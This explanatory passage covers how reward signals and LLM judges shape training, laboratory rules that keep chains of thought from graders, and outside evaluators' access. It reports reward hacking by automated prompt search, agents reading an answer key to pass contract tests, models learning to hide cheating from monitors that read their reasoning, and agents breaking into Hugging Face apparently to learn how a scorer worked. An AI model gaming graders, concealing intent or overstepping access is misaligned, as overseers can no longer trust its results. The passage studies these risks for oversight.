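The software discarded 35% to 49% of the groups graded by programs. It kept every group graded by the judge, because the forced rankings always produced some difference in reward. Out of every 100 prompts, about 70 graded by the judge and 17 graded by programs therefore affected the policy, a ratio of roughly 80:20. Generating replacements for the discarded groups made each step 2.27 times slower. The researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. They had missed the problem at first because they were monitoring only the judge's groups.

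They calculate that choosing problems of intermediate difficulty would cut the discards more than tenfold. Their failed run is therefore poor evidence about a true 70:30 mix, but it shows that the weights in a training plan can differ a lot from each signal's actual influence. This matters for cases like GPT-4o, where the company's explanation depends on the signals' actual influence.

### Agreement on the cases used for tuning

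Many companies use prompted judges and improve them by rewriting their instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running automated systems that rewrite prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. These systems search for whatever raises a judge's score, though they don't change any model's parameters.

In one project, a judge rated the quality of software directories from 1 to 5. After tuning, it matched the correct rating exactly on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80%), but on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the full set includes the 15 used for tuning, the judge matched the correct rating on 16 of the other 39 (41%).

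Some of this drop may come from the labels. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. The figure for the full set therefore mostly measures agreement with that model, whose mistakes count against the judge. The 80% is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for 15 cases runs from about 52% to 96%, even before allowing for the tuning.

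Four rounds of rewriting the grading criteria did not improve the judge's agreement with the labels. Agreement then rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories, when Wahi required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Zhang and colleagues favored putting the verdict first, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues measured the trained policies rather than agreement with labels.

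Wahi also describes ways in which the automated search raised scores without improving anything:

- An early version replaced the judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software filled in a 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty rubric as the best.
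- Another judge favored certain keywords in explanations. The search added them to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system became no better at finding problems in contracts.
- Agents with access to stored files read the answer key and passed all 47 contract cases. Without that access, they passed 68.1%.

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks overrule the judge. According to the paper, such checks rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds of rewriting. In six of these cases, a model had approved a change that lowered performance when tested, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

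The paper also shows why such accounts need checking. It counts the deleted rubric among the 13 cases that the checks stopped, but elsewhere says that an automated check promoted it and only a human audit caught it. Wahi acknowledges that the results come from single runs with one family of models, on internal systems that outsiders can't examine.

### What laboratories let graders see

Gnani's judge didn't see the policy's reasoning, and OpenAI now recommends this arrangement for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning with its most capable models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes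 before acting or answering. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read this reasoning.

A model that writes in its reasoning that it is going to cheat is easy to catch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a model as more "monitorable" than one that leaves the intention out. If a grader reads the reasoning and lowers the reward when the model states this intention, training can remove the cheating or only the statement. Either change avoids the penalty, but the second produces a model that still cheats and is harder to catch.

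Practice has sometimes differed from the guidelines. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally let graders use chains of thought ("CoT"). It said that it still aims to avoid this and is improving its internal processes. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that this happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor.

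Training can still change a model's reasoning when the grader never sees it. GRPO reinforces reasoning that tends to lead to high grades, and other parts of the reward can affect the reasoning directly. Gnani's bonus for short reasoning did this, and by the end of that run there was no written reasoning left to monitor.

A grader that has no access to the reasoning may also reward cheating that is evident only in that reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend separate live monitoring, along with graders that penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines also recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

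Graders can themselves become a target. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, found that the attack was apparently aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked.

### Outside access to a developer's evidence

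Independent assessors are beginning to get some of the access needed to check developers' accounts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can examine saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, which could include looking at what the graders rewarded.

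Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.
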